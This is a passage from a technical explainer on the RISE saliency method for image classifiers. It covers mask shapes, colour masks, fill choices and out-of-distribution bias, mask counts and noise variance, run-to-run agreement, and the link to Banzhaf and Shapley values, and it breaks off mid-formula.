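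The range of fragment sizes is meant to suit objects of different sizes. In tests with the pointing game, Yang and colleagues found that adding more divisions improved the results at first and then made them worse. Very small or very large fragments also made the results worse. Moderate smoothing of the fragments' borders made little difference, which suggests that the exact outlines are not crucial.

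The MFPP paper reports that its method equals or beats earlier black-box methods. But the standard version uses 20,000 masks, while RISE uses 4,000 or 8,000, so its maps must look cleaner partly because of the larger sample. The faster version of MFPP, with 4,000 masks, is a fairer comparison, and it also gave better maps than RISE on several of the photographs in the paper.

MFPP shares LIME's drawback that superpixel borders may not match the regions the classifier uses, so a map may trace a bird's outline because of the segmentation rather than what the classifier used. Hatakeyama and colleagues built on RISE partly because LIME's explanations are sensitive to how the image is divided into superpixels.

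Researchers have not settled what shape to hide. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that random masks may not match real tissue regions on a microscope slide. It also describes Transformer Input Sampling, which leaves out some of a vision transformer's image-patch tokens instead of hiding pixels. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) assigns importance to shapes it extracts from the image, from details covering less than 1% of the picture to regions covering more than half.

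GLAS, which Sakowicz describes as inspired by RISE, avoids borders altogether by sampling the image through Gaussian spots laid out on a grid. One version removes each salient area after finding it and then searches again, which helps when an image contains several objects of the same class and the most prominent one would otherwise dominate the map.

### Masks that change the colour

The RISE map for "cow" in the photograph of the sheep highlighted the black sheep but could not show whether its colour or its shape was responsible. Hatakeyama and colleagues designed MC-RISE (Multi-Color RISE) for such questions. Its masks paint over parts of the image in different colours.

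The program paints each cell with a probability of one half, choosing red, green, blue, white or black with equal probability. It then enlarges and shifts the grid as RISE does, so the paint blends into the picture at the edges of a cell. The method produces five maps, one per colour. A pixel's value in the red map is the average score when the pixel is red minus the average score when it is left unpainted. A negative value means that red paint lowers the score, so the original pixel was raising it. If the value is positive, the classifier would give a higher score if that part of the picture were red.

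If a region is negative in all five maps, its texture or shape probably matters more than its colour. On one blue traffic sign with a white arrow, the arrow was negative for every colour, while the area around it was positive for blue and green. The classifier seems to have relied on the arrow's shape and the bluish colour around it, which an ordinary RISE map cannot separate.

The colour maps can also suggest why a classifier made a mistake. One classifier mistook a "priority road" sign for "no vehicles". In the maps for "priority road", red had a strongly positive value at the centre of the sign. Hatakeyama and colleagues suggest that the photograph lacked red there, possibly because of overexposure. Painting the centre red and running the classifier again would test this directly.

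To measure the benefit, they adapted the deletion score to paint each pixel in the colour that the maps predict will lower the model's score most, instead of black. On German traffic signs with ResNet50, MC-RISE scored 0.020 and RISE 0.063. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, 0.098 against 0.105, probably because texture matters more than colour for most ImageNet classes. The test favours MC-RISE somewhat, since a RISE map gives no information about which colour to use, so part of the advantage on traffic signs probably comes from more damaging colours rather than a better ranking of the pixels.

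The extra information also comes with more noise. With five colours and 8,000 masks, a given pixel is red in only about 800 of them, whereas RISE at *p* = ½ shows each pixel in about 4,000.

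## What replaces the hidden pixels

RISE seems to need no fill, because it simply multiplies the image by the mask, but multiplication is itself a choice of fill.

### The fill formula

Let *A* be the fill, an image of the same size as the original image *I*. For a mask *M*, the masked image is

*M* ⊙ *I* + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *A*

Mask values between 0 and 1 blend the two images. If the fill is black, every number in *A* is 0, so only *M* ⊙ *I* remains.

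The original RISE experiments multiply by the mask after preprocessing, when the program has already subtracted the dataset's mean colour, μ. The network therefore receives *M* ⊙ (*I* − μ), which is equal to

( *M* ⊙ *I* + (1 − *M*) ⊙ μ ) − μ

This is the fill formula with *A* = μ, followed by the usual preprocessing. For ImageNet, the mean colour is a grey with RGB values of about 124, 116 and 104 out of 255. A pixel with a red value of 200 and a mask value of 0.5 ends up at 162, halfway to the grey, rather than at 100, as it would with a black fill. *Explaining by Removing* lists RISE's fill as "zeros", which is true of the network's input, but using black pixels in the original image gives different masked images.

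The fill colour matters most when it resembles the object. Suppose a black sheep fills one cell, and the score for "cow" is 0.9 when the sheep is visible and 0.1 when grey covers it. At *p* = ½ the contrast is 0.4. Changing only the fill to black could leave a dark shape that still scores 0.6, which would reduce the contrast to 0.15.

### Five fills on the same photographs

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested how much the fill affects RISE. They ran ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and made a map for the top class of each, using 16,384 masks per map. The five fills were black, mid-grey, white, the mean colour (zero after preprocessing) and a blurred copy of the photograph (Gaussian, σ = 10). They kept only images whose maps had converged (independent sets of masks gave nearly the same map),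 so sampling noise is unlikely to explain large differences between fills.

Brunke and colleagues show four examples, and the highlighted regions changed with the fill in all of them. In a photograph of several people, one fill highlighted more of them than another did. In a photograph of a bird, one fill highlighted the left wing and another the feet. They conclude that such methods are unreliable and should not be used in practice. That is a strong conclusion to draw from four pictures, which show that the fill can change the highlighted regions but not how often it does.

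A common rule is to choose a fill that scores close to zero on its own. Brunke and colleagues followed it when they rejected weaker blurs and chose σ = 10, which brought the probability to about zero. But when Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) completely blurred 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the same σ in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. A blurred fill can therefore leave much of the evidence for a class in the image, and the map then shows where fine detail matters.

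The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports no agreement on the best way to erase part of an image. A user can at least check how the fill affects the map by running RISE twice, with the same masks but a different fill each time. A region that is bright in only one of the maps is probably bright because of the fill. The second run doubles the computing time.

### The out-of-distribution objection

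Even if a classifier gives a score of zero to an image made only of the fill, the same fill can distort the score when it covers half a photograph. Classifiers learn from whole photographs, so a half-hidden one is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A low score may mean that the mask hid the evidence, or only that the classifier works poorly on images partly covered in grey.

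In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, ResNet-50 recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391. Greying out the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. A RISE mask that hid the background in this way would add almost nothing to the car's saliency, even though it shows the car.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel squares. With half of each photograph hidden, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which look like the mask pattern. Even with a quarter hidden, when its prediction changed, the new class was largely unrelated to the photograph. Filling the squares with the mean colour or random colours gave similar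 results, and blurring them reduced the bias but did not remove it.

RISE's masks are probably less harmful than these. Their cells are about 37 pixels wide and have soft edges, and Jain and colleagues found that the bias was weaker with very large squares.

If the damage to the score depends only on how many cells are hidden, every cell's saliency falls by the same amount and the ranking of the pixels stays the same. The ranking can change if the damage depends on which cells are hidden, and there is some evidence that it does. When Agarwal and Nguyen slid a grey square across photographs, the probability often fell before the square reached the object, which left a broad halo around the object in the map.

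Jain and colleagues also made LIME explanations of ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The regions ranked highest with one colour matched those ranked highest with another barely better than randomly chosen regions would. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, since each explanation used only 1,000 masked copies to rank 196 squares. Even so, RISE may have the same problem, since it also hides many regions at once.

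### RISE+: giving less weight to abnormal images

RISE+ keeps the masks and the fill but reduces the influence of masked images that look abnormal. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, multiply each score by an inlier score *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, which ranges from 0 to 1:

*S*<sup>+</sup>(λ) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*<sub>*i*</sub>) · *s*<sub>*i*</sub> · *M*<sub>*i*</sub>(λ)

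To compute the inlier score, a second network trained on the same dataset measures how closely an image resembles its most similar class. The program rescales this similarity so that the whole photograph gets 1 and a completely grey image gets 0. For example, if the similarity is 0.8 for the photograph and 0.2 for the grey image, a masked copy with a similarity of 0.5 is halfway between them and gets an inlier score of 0.5.

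Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet and on Pascal VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 classes:

| Dataset | Classifier | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, RISE+ | Pointing game, RISE | Pointing game, RISE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| VOC | ResNet50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 87.6% | 88.8% |
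| VOC | VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 95.3% | 94.0% |

The gains on ImageNet are small, and the deletion scores on VOC are clearly worse. RISE+ does better on both datasets under a modified deletion score, which multiplies the classifier's score by the inlier score at every step, but this score includes the method's own correction. In a user study, 39 people preferred the RISE+ maps, but the researchers chose the images from those where the two methods visibly differed. People can also only judge whether a map looks sensible, not whether it matches what the classifier used.

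RISE+ improved most on the roughly 7% of images for which RISE's map was little more than the average of all its masks. This happens when the classifier gives nearly the same score whatever the mask hides. On such images from ImageNet, RISE+ raised ResNet50's pointing accuracy from 79% to 95%. However, if the classifier's score is constant, the masks differ in the formula only by their inlier scores. The map then shows which regions make the picture look normal to the second network. Those regions will usually include the object, so the map does well in the pointing game even though it contains almost no information about the classifier.

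Training the second network on four GPUs took 68 minutes for VOC and 144 hours for ImageNet. It also requires suitable training images, which a customer of a commercial service may not have.

### Filling the gaps with a generative model

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a gap in a picture with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen used one called DeepFill-v1 to replace the hidden pixels in three explanation methods, including LIME and the sliding square of Zeiler and Fergus, but not RISE. On ImageNet, LIME's deletion score improved from 0.136 to 0.117 and the sliding square's from 0.200 to 0.177. LIME's maps also varied less from one random sample to the next.

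The reduced variation probably matters most for RISE, which also relies on random samples. With grey fill, the classifier labelled about a fifth of LIME's masked images as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom), whatever the original photograph showed. For one photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog breed, the grey-filled copies scored close to zero regardless of what was hidden. The inpainted copies often scored high unless the dog's eye was missing, so their scores contained information about the eye.

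Agarwal and Nguyen tested how thoroughly each fill removes an object by replacing the bird in 1,000 photographs. A classifier still gave the right class for 26.4% of the pictures when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they replaced it with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Noise did best by this measure but looks the least natural, so a low figure can reflect damage to the picture as well as clean removal.

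The inpainter took about 0.2 seconds per image on one 2017-era GPU. Since each mask leaves a different gap, inpainting for a map with 8,000 masks would take about 27 minutes. Quality also suffers when the mask hides too much. When only the bird in an image was left visible, DeepFill-v1 filled the background with stray feathers and beaks. Qiu and colleagues object that even a convincing inpainted image may be out of distribution for the classifier.

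Inpainting also changes what the map measures. When a square covered part of the freight car, the inpainter drew the missing part back in. A region the inpainter can guess from its surroundings therefore gets a low value, even if the classifier relies on it. *Explaining by Removing* defends this kind of result, arguing that the only way to remove pixels consistently with the rules of probability is to average the score over everything the gap might contain, given the visible pixels. A region's value then depends on what it adds to the rest of the picture. One inpainted copy per mask roughly approximates that average, with an accuracy that depends on the inpainter.

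### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so a program can drop the hidden patches instead of filling them. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50, by contrast, needs a value for every pixel.

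Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer, ViT-S, usually kept its original prediction even after the tokens for large parts of the image were removed, and that when the prediction changed, the new one was usually related to the old. Removing tokens assumes that a network trained on complete sets of tokens can handle incomplete ones. They tested this by retraining ViT-S with half the patches missing, which changed its behaviour very little. Part of the advantage comes from the architecture, because ViT-S was also much less biased than ResNet-50 when patches were blacked out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same difference in a few example images, which transformers classify correctly without the hidden tokens and ResNet-50 gets wrong.

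Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, combine token dropping with RISE's weighted average. Their method, TIS, drops half of the 196 tokens for each mask and divides each patch's total score by the number of masks that kept the patch. They used 1,024 masks, compared with 4,000 for RISE, and each run is faster because the network processes fewer tokens. They report better insertion, deletion and pointing results than earlier methods for transformers. But TIS derives its masks from the network's activations instead of drawing them at random, so the improvement may not come from dropping tokens. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes transformer versions of RISE as promising but still needing systematic validation.

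Dropping tokens requires access to the inside of the model, so it is not a black-box method. A user who can only send pictures to a transformer still has to paint over the patches, which can make the model's prediction wrong. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When black squares covered irrelevant parts of the scan, its prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

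The same technique could in principle work on vision-language models, which take both images and text. Englebert and colleagues suggest this as a next step but do not test it, and Sridhar and colleagues test only separate image and text models.

### Training on masked images, or correcting the output

A developer can make masked images familiar to a network by including them in its training. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half their patches blacked out at random, and the retrained network's answers changed much less as patches were removed. Before retraining, removing the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the network's answers about as quickly as removing random ones. After retraining, removing LIME's regions had a clearly larger effect than removing random ones.

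Training a ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four GPUs. A more serious problem is that the retrained network is a different model and may rely on different features. This doesn't matter to a developer who deploys the retrained network, but an auditor who retrains a copy of an existing model will be explaining the copy instead of the original.

MCal, proposed by Sridhar and colleagues, corrects the model's output without changing the model. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each. MCal fits the matrix and constants using whole and masked versions of many images, adjusting them until the masked versions tend to get the same class as the whole ones. In the group's medical tests, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did, and improved explanations of brain scans from LIME and from SHAP, a related method based on game theory. They did not test it with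 RISE.

MCal's target is the class of the whole image, even when the mask hides the tumour. The correction can therefore fix a general lean towards "healthy", but it has only the model's logits to indicate whether the evidence is still visible. It is easy to fit when there are few classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the full version has about a million parameters and could easily overfit a small set of images. MCal doesn't need access to the model's weights or gradients, which makes it the closest of these remedies to RISE's black-box setting, but some commercial services do not return the logits it needs.

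## How many masks are needed, and how noisy the map is

For masks with hard edges, a short formula gives the size of the random error in a RISE map.

### The variance of a cell's value

Each mask adds one term to the value of a pixel λ:

*X* = *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*) · *M*(λ) / *p*

The term is 0 if the mask hides the pixel and the score divided by *p* if the mask shows it. The RISE value is the average of *N* such terms. Since the masks are independent, the variance of the average (its expected squared distance from the exact value) is the variance of one term divided by *N*. The variance of one term is

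Var(*X*) = E(*X*<sup>2</sup>) − E(*X*)<sup>2</sup>

E(*X*) is the pixel's exact importance, *S*(λ). To find E(*X*<sup>2</sup>), note that *M*(λ) is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing. The expected value of *f*<sup>2</sup> · *M*(λ) is therefore *p* times the mean squared score over the masks that show the pixel, and dividing by *p*<sup>2</sup> leaves a single *p* in the denominator. The variance of the RISE value is

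Var = 1/*N* · ( E( *f*<sup>2</sup> | *M*(λ) = 1 ) / *p* − *S*(λ)<sup>2</sup> )

The typical error is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so it falls as one over the square root of *N*. Halving it takes four times as many runs of the model.

In the image of five goldfish, the score is 0.9 if at least one fish is visible and 0.1 if none is. For an empty cell at *p* = ½, the mean squared score is 0.785 and the cell's exact saliency value is 0.875, so the variance of the estimate from *N* masks is (1.570 − 0.766) / *N*. The typical error is 0.020 with 2,000 masks, 0.010 with 8,000 and 0.005 with 32,000.

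A mean square is a variance plus a squared mean, so the formula also splits into two parts:

Var = 1/*N* · ( Var( *f* | *M*(λ) = 1 ) / *p* + *S*(λ)<sup>2</sup> · (1 − *p*) / *p* )

The first part comes from differences in score among the masks that show the pixel, and the second comes from chance variation in how many masks show it. For an empty goldfish cell at *p* = ½, the second part makes up 95% of the variance, so nearly all the noise is unrelated to how the classifier responds to the image.

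### Five goldfish with 8,000 masks

An error that raises every cell equally does no harm, since the information in the map is in the differences between cells. The noise to compare with the contrast is therefore the noise in the difference between two irrelevant cells. A mask affects this difference only if it shows one of the cells and hides the other, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The mask then moves the difference up or down by its score divided by *p*. The variance of the difference is

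2(1 − *p*) / (*N* · *p*) · E( *f*<sup>2</sup> )

With 8,000 masks and *p* = ½, the noise is 0.014 and the contrast between a fish and an empty cell is 0.025, less than twice as large. At *p* = 0.1, the noise doubles to 0.028 because fewer masks show any given cell and each counts for more. The contrast rises much more, to 0.47, which is about 17 times the noise.

At *p* = ½, where the contrast is 1.8 times the noise, a user looking at the finished map would have trouble telling a fish from the brightest patch of empty water. In an image with 49 cells, 44 of them empty, the highest-scoring empty cell will typically come out about 0.022 above the average for empty cells, and a fish is only 0.025 above that average.

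### Subtracting the mean score

Most of this noise is avoidable. Before weighting the masks, the program can subtract the average score of the whole sample, *f̄*, from each score:

1 / (*N* · *p*) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ( *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *f̄* ) · *M*<sub>*i*</sub>(λ)

Subtracting the mean score from every mask's score lowers every exact value by the same amount, so the contrast stays the same. In the formula for the noise, however, the variance of the scores replaces their mean square. At *p* = ½ the goldfish scores have a mean square of 0.785 but a variance of only 0.019, because nearly every mask scores 0.9. The mean is the best constant to subtract, since any other would leave a larger mean square.

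| Keep probability | Scores | Contrast | Noise with 8,000 masks | Masks needed for a contrast ten times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Raw | 0.025 | 0.014 | 251,000 |
| 0.5 | Mean subtracted | 0.025 | 0.002 | 6,200 |
| 0.1 | Raw | 0.472 | 0.028 | 2,700 |
| 0.1 | Mean subtracted | 0.472 | 0.019 | 1,200 |

The gain is smaller at *p* = 0.1, where the scores do vary from mask to mask. Neither case requires extra runs of the model.

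Subtracting the average score from the finished map, as debiased RISE in effect does, removes no noise, because every pixel loses the same amount. Subtracting it from each mask's score before computing the map takes more from pixels that happened to be shown more often, so it can change the ranking of the pixels. In the sample of four masks on the four-cell image, the RISE formula gave the three irrelevant cells 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45. Subtracting the average score of 0.7 first changes these to −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and gives the relevant cell 0.3. Dividing by the actual number of masks that showed each pixel has nearly the same effect on irrelevant cells.

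Subtracting the mean score saves more masks on fine grids. Splitting each cell into four requires four times as many masks if the program subtracts the mean. With raw scores it can require up to sixteen times as many, because the noise from uneven visibility stays the same while the contrast falls.

For some models, RISE would be useless without subtracting the mean. *GeoXplain* does this as part of a regression in its version of RISE for weather forecasts. Otherwise, with 1,024 hard-edged masks at *p* = ½, a forecast of 260 kelvin would produce an error of about 8 kelvin in every cell. By comparison, replacing the input fields with smoothed copies in one of the toolkit's test cases changed the forecast temperature by only about half a kelvin.

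These figures need a small correction for soft-edged masks. RISE's blending and random shifts make mask values vary less than zeros and ones do, which reduces the noise from uneven visibility by about a third. But the contrast of a one-pixel feature can fall by more than half. Blending also gives neighbouring pixels nearly the same error, so the noise appears as smooth blotches about the size of a cell, which are easy to mistake for features.

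### How many masks people use

Petsiuk and colleagues say they chose 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50 empirically, without giving a further reason. Perhaps ResNet50, the better classifier, keeps a high score on more of the masked images, which would raise the noise and lower the contrast. Other papers use similar numbers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid for both of its datasets. No single number can suit every image, since even for one goldfish picture the number needed ranges from about 1,200 to 251,000, depending on the keep probability and the treatment of the mean.

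Petsiuk and colleagues ran each experiment three times. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0005 for ResNet50's deletion score and 0.6 percentage points for its pointing accuracy on the VOC photographs. They take the small spread in pointing accuracy as a sign that the random choice of masks matters little. But these are averages over whole datasets, which can be steady even when individual maps vary. Sakowicz repeated the ImageNet experiment with the same settings and reported a spread in the deletion score of 0.0145, about 29 times as large as theirs. He could not explain the discrepancy. A likely reason is that he measured the spread between runs on each image and then averaged it over the images, while they measured the spread of the whole-dataset average.

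### Agreement between independent runs

Sakowicz compared independent runs more directly. He measured agreement with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures by their brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and gives 1 for identical pictures. These are his RISE results on 142 ImageNet photographs with a single object, averaged over four grid sizes and two keep probabilities:

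| Masks | SSIM between runs | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.957 | 0.125 | 0.616 | 75.9% |
| 250 | 0.982 | 0.111 | 0.639 | 83.1% |
| 500 | 0.991 | 0.105 | 0.651 | 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.098 | 0.661 | 85.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.670 | 86.6% |

The deletion score improved by another 13% between 500 and 4,000 masks, even though 500 masks are plenty by SSIM alone. The SSIM figures fit the variance formula well. Their shortfall from 1 is 0.043 with 100 masks, 0.0043 with 1,000 and 0.0012 with 4,000, so it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of masks, as a squared error should be.

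Brunke and colleagues used far more masks and still reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They made three maps of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a new set of 32,768 masks for each map, and measured how much the maps differed. By their criterion, the maps converged for only 389 of the photographs. They did converge for a photograph of a bull mastiff, but some were still too far apart at 8,000 masks, the number used in the original experiments. For a photograph of several goldfish, the maps were far from the threshold at *p* = ½, and at *p* = 0.1 they converged only as the number of masks approached the maximum. Finer grids made the maps more similar for one photograph of a dog and less similar for another.

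The results in *GeoXplain* fall between these two, with a correlation of 0.68 between independent maps at 1,024 masks. *GeoXplain* used a weather model called Aurora and a grid of 18 by 36 cells. If the noise variance falls as 1/*N*, the correlation between two independent maps should be *N* / (*N* + *c*), where *c* is the number of masks at which it reaches one half. A correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks gives a *c* of about 480. The formula then predicts 0.06 for 32 masks, which matches the reported value, and 0.89 for 4,000.

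*GeoXplain* also reports a "self-correlation" that rises from about 0.30 to 1.00 over the same range. This seems to compare each run with its own final map. If so, the last figure would be 1.00 however noisy the map was, because it compares the map with itself.

A milder form of this problem affects studies that use one long run as the reference. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) treats a map from 10,000 runs of the model as converged and compares maps from fewer runs with it by rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the pixels. For RISE, the correlation was 0.65 after 1,000 runs and only 0.73 after 7,000. The correlation may rise slowly because some images have maps that settle early while others have maps that stay mostly noise. The reference map is also noisy, which limits how high the correlation can go. *Making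 Sense of Dependence* (2022) uses a reference of 13,000 samples in a similar test on 100 ImageNet photographs, and puts "asymptotical" in quotation marks because the reference is not a true limit.

### Why the verdicts differ

How noisy a map appears depends on the measure. Two independent maps of the five goldfish, each made on a 49-cell grid from 8,000 masks at *p* = ½ with raw scores, differ by 0.014 in a typical cell. That is only 1.6% of the cell's value, so the maps are almost identical by this measure. But the correlation between them is only about 0.37, because the fish stand out so little. Subtracting the mean score would raise the correlation to 0.96 with the same masks and model runs.

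SSIM tends to be high when two maps share the same large offset, because they already agree in brightness. Sakowicz points out that a keep probability *p* of 1 would give perfectly consistent maps with no information in them, since every mask would show the whole image. In Sakowicz's results on the 9 by 9 grid, raising *p* from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the SSIM between runs from 0.998 to 0.999. It also tripled the spread of the pointing-game results between runs, so the brightest pixel became less reliable even though the maps looked more alike.

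Rank correlation errs in the other direction, by understating how stable a map is. It counts all pixels equally, but in most photographs many pixels are irrelevant and have no true order, so noise shuffles their ranks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that unrelated ranks give the lowest expected rank correlation, unless the two maps tend to order the pixels in opposite ways. A low rank correlation may therefore mean that the background is noisy while the main region is stable.

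Brunke and colleagues used the L<sup>2</sup> distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixels) and counted a photograph as converged if the distance was below 2,000. They chose this threshold because it marked the peak of the histogram of distances, and they confirmed by eye that it gave good results. A threshold at the peak will usually leave many images above it, so the figure of 389 depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

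The scale of their maps matters too. A distance of 2,000 over 50,176 pixels is a typical difference of about 9 per pixel, which is impossible for maps of probabilities between 0 and 1. The maps were probably stretched to a wider range, such as the 0 to 255 of an ordinary greyscale picture, where 9 would be 3.5% of the range. Stretching magnifies the noise in a map with little contrast. This would explain why their goldfish photograph converged only at the lower keep probability, although the absolute noise is larger there. In the five-goldfish example with 32,768 masks, the noise is 28% of the contrast at *p* = ½ and 3% at *p* = 0.1.

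RISE always converges eventually because it averages bounded scores, although Brunke and colleagues write that it "does not converge" for some images. Convergence may take impractically long. At *p* = ½, the goldfish example would need about 3 million masks to reduce the noise to the same 3% of the contrast, or about 75,000 with the mean subtracted.

Differences in the images and grids explain some of the remaining disagreement. Sakowicz's figures are for photographs of single objects, where random masks work well. They are also for grids of 16 to 81 cells, while Aurora's grid has 648.

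### The fewest masks any method could use

The figures above apply to RISE's own way of combining scores. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask how few masked images could be enough for any method. They treat an explanation as a message sent over a noisy channel. The masks go in, the scores come out, and the user must infer from them which features are relevant.

The number of bits needed to identify the relevant cells depends on how many sets of cells are possible. There are 1,906,884 ways to choose 5 cells out of 49, so identifying the right set takes about 21 bits, or 21 yes-or-no questions. With 256 cells, there are 8.8 billion ways, and it takes 33 bits.

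Each score supplies a limited amount of information, and the most it can supply is the capacity of the channel. If the score is a sum of contributions from the visible features plus Gaussian noise, one score gives at most

½ · log<sub>2</sub>( 1 + *V* / σ<sup>2</sup> ) bits

where *V* is the variance that comes from the unknown contributions and σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the noise. If *V* is three times σ<sup>2</sup>, this is one bit, and finding 5 relevant cells out of 49 takes at least 21 masks. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if the explanation requires more bits per mask than the capacity, the chance of naming the wrong set approaches certainty as the problem grows. This is true even if the user chooses each mask in the light of the earlier scores. Below the capacity, a search through every possible set succeeds with a probability that approaches 1, at least for the linear model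 with Gaussian noise.

They tested this with 12 features, 2 of them relevant. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits of information. The exhaustive search went from failure to success at close to the theoretical minimum number of masks. Lasso, a regression that favours explanations with few features, stood in for LIME and needed more masks. Ordinary least squares on all 12 features stood in for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, and needed the most.

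Karakaya and Ercetin do not analyse RISE. They assume that only a few features matter and that the score is roughly linear in them, and they treat any departure from linearity as noise. When they added strong interactions between features in another experiment, both regressions kept making errors even with no random noise.

The goldfish score is far from linear, but counting bits still gives a lower limit on the number of masks needed. At *p* = ½, the score is 0.9 in 31 masks out of 32, so each mask's score carries only 0.20 bits. No method could then be sure of finding the five fish with fewer than about 104 masks. At *p* = 0.1, the two possible scores are almost equally common, so each mask's score carries 0.98 bits and the limit falls to 22 masks.

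RISE is nowhere near these limits, as the goldfish example shows. A mask that scores 0.1 shows no fish, so every cell visible in it is empty. Of 500 masks at *p* = ½, about 16 will score 0.1, and the chance that they rule out all 44 empty cells is about 98%. RISE gives those 16 masks the least weight, so its average comes mostly from the other 484, which contain very little information about where the fish are. Elimination works only because this model has no noise and its rule is known in advance, neither of which is true of a real classifier. Still, even when a map is noisy, the same scores may contain enough information for a better one if the program combines them differently.

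A more detailed map takes more information to specify. Karakaya and Ercetin divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more superpixels while keeping the number of masked images at 300. In place of a classifier, they used a function that summed the brightness of the face and added some noise. The recovered explanation matched the true one well when there were far fewer than 150 superpixels, but the match collapsed as their number approached and passed 300. They attribute this to the information limit. But the explanation came from a linear regression, which cannot determine 300 separate weights from fewer than 300 scores, so the collapse near that number may be due more to the regression than to the limit.

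### Comparing two halves

A user can measure the noise in a map without extra model runs. The program builds one map from the odd-numbered masks and another from the even-numbered masks, subtracting each half's own mean score, and the user compares the two. The two maps are independent, and their average is the final map. The masks must be fresh random draws, because a quasi-random design, which spreads its samples evenly, would make the halves dependent.

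If the correlation between the halves is *r*, the expected correlation between the full map and another full map from fresh masks is

2*r* / (1 + *r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to judge the reliability of a test from its two halves. If a goldfish map uses 8,000 masks at *p* = ½ with raw scores, its halves will correlate at about 0.23, which gives 0.37 for the full map. By the same rule for how noise shrinks, a correlation of 0.9 would take about 123,000 masks. Subtracting the mean raises the correlation between the halves to about 0.93 with the same 8,000 masks.

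The correlation between the two halves is uncertain because a map on a 7 by 7 grid has only about 40 to 50 independent values, despite its 50,176 pixels. A moderate correlation could easily be off by 0.1. It also helps to check whether the brightest region is in the same place in both halves, since most readers look there first.

Agreement between maps made from two halves of the masks rules out only sampling noise, because both maps use the same fill, grid and keep probability, and a distortion from any of these will appear in both. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends reporting the number, size and stride of the masks with every RISE map. The keep probability and the agreement between the halves are also worth reporting, because 8,000 masks can be far more than one photograph needs but far too few for another.

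## How the estimate relates to Banzhaf and Shapley values

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a group's earnings among its members when some of them earn more together than apart. A masked image can be treated as such a game, with the cells as players, the visible cells as a coalition, and the model's score as the coalition's payoff. In this game, RISE estimates a close relative of the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s as a measure of voting power.

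### Banzhaf, weighted Banzhaf and Shapley

Let *n* be the number of cells and *u*(*S*) the model's score when exactly the cells in the set *S* are visible. If *S* does not contain cell *i*, the cell's marginal contribution to *S* is the change in score when the cell joins:

*u*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *u*(*S*)

The Banzhaf, weighted Banzhaf and Shapley values are averages of this quantity over the sets that leave out *i*. They differ only in how they weight the sets.

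The Banzhaf value weights all 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> sets equally:

ψ<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 / 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> · Σ<sub>*S*</sub> ( *u*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *u*(*S*) )

The weighted Banzhaf value weights each set by its probability when every other cell is visible with probability *p*. Writing |*S*| for the number of cells in *S*:

ψ<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*) = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> *p*<sup>|*S*|</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1−|*S*|</sup> · ( *u*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *u*(*S*) )

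At *p* = ½ all the weights are equal, and this is the ordinary Banzhaf value.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each size of set the same total weight and divides it equally among the sets of that size. If C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets as large as *S*:

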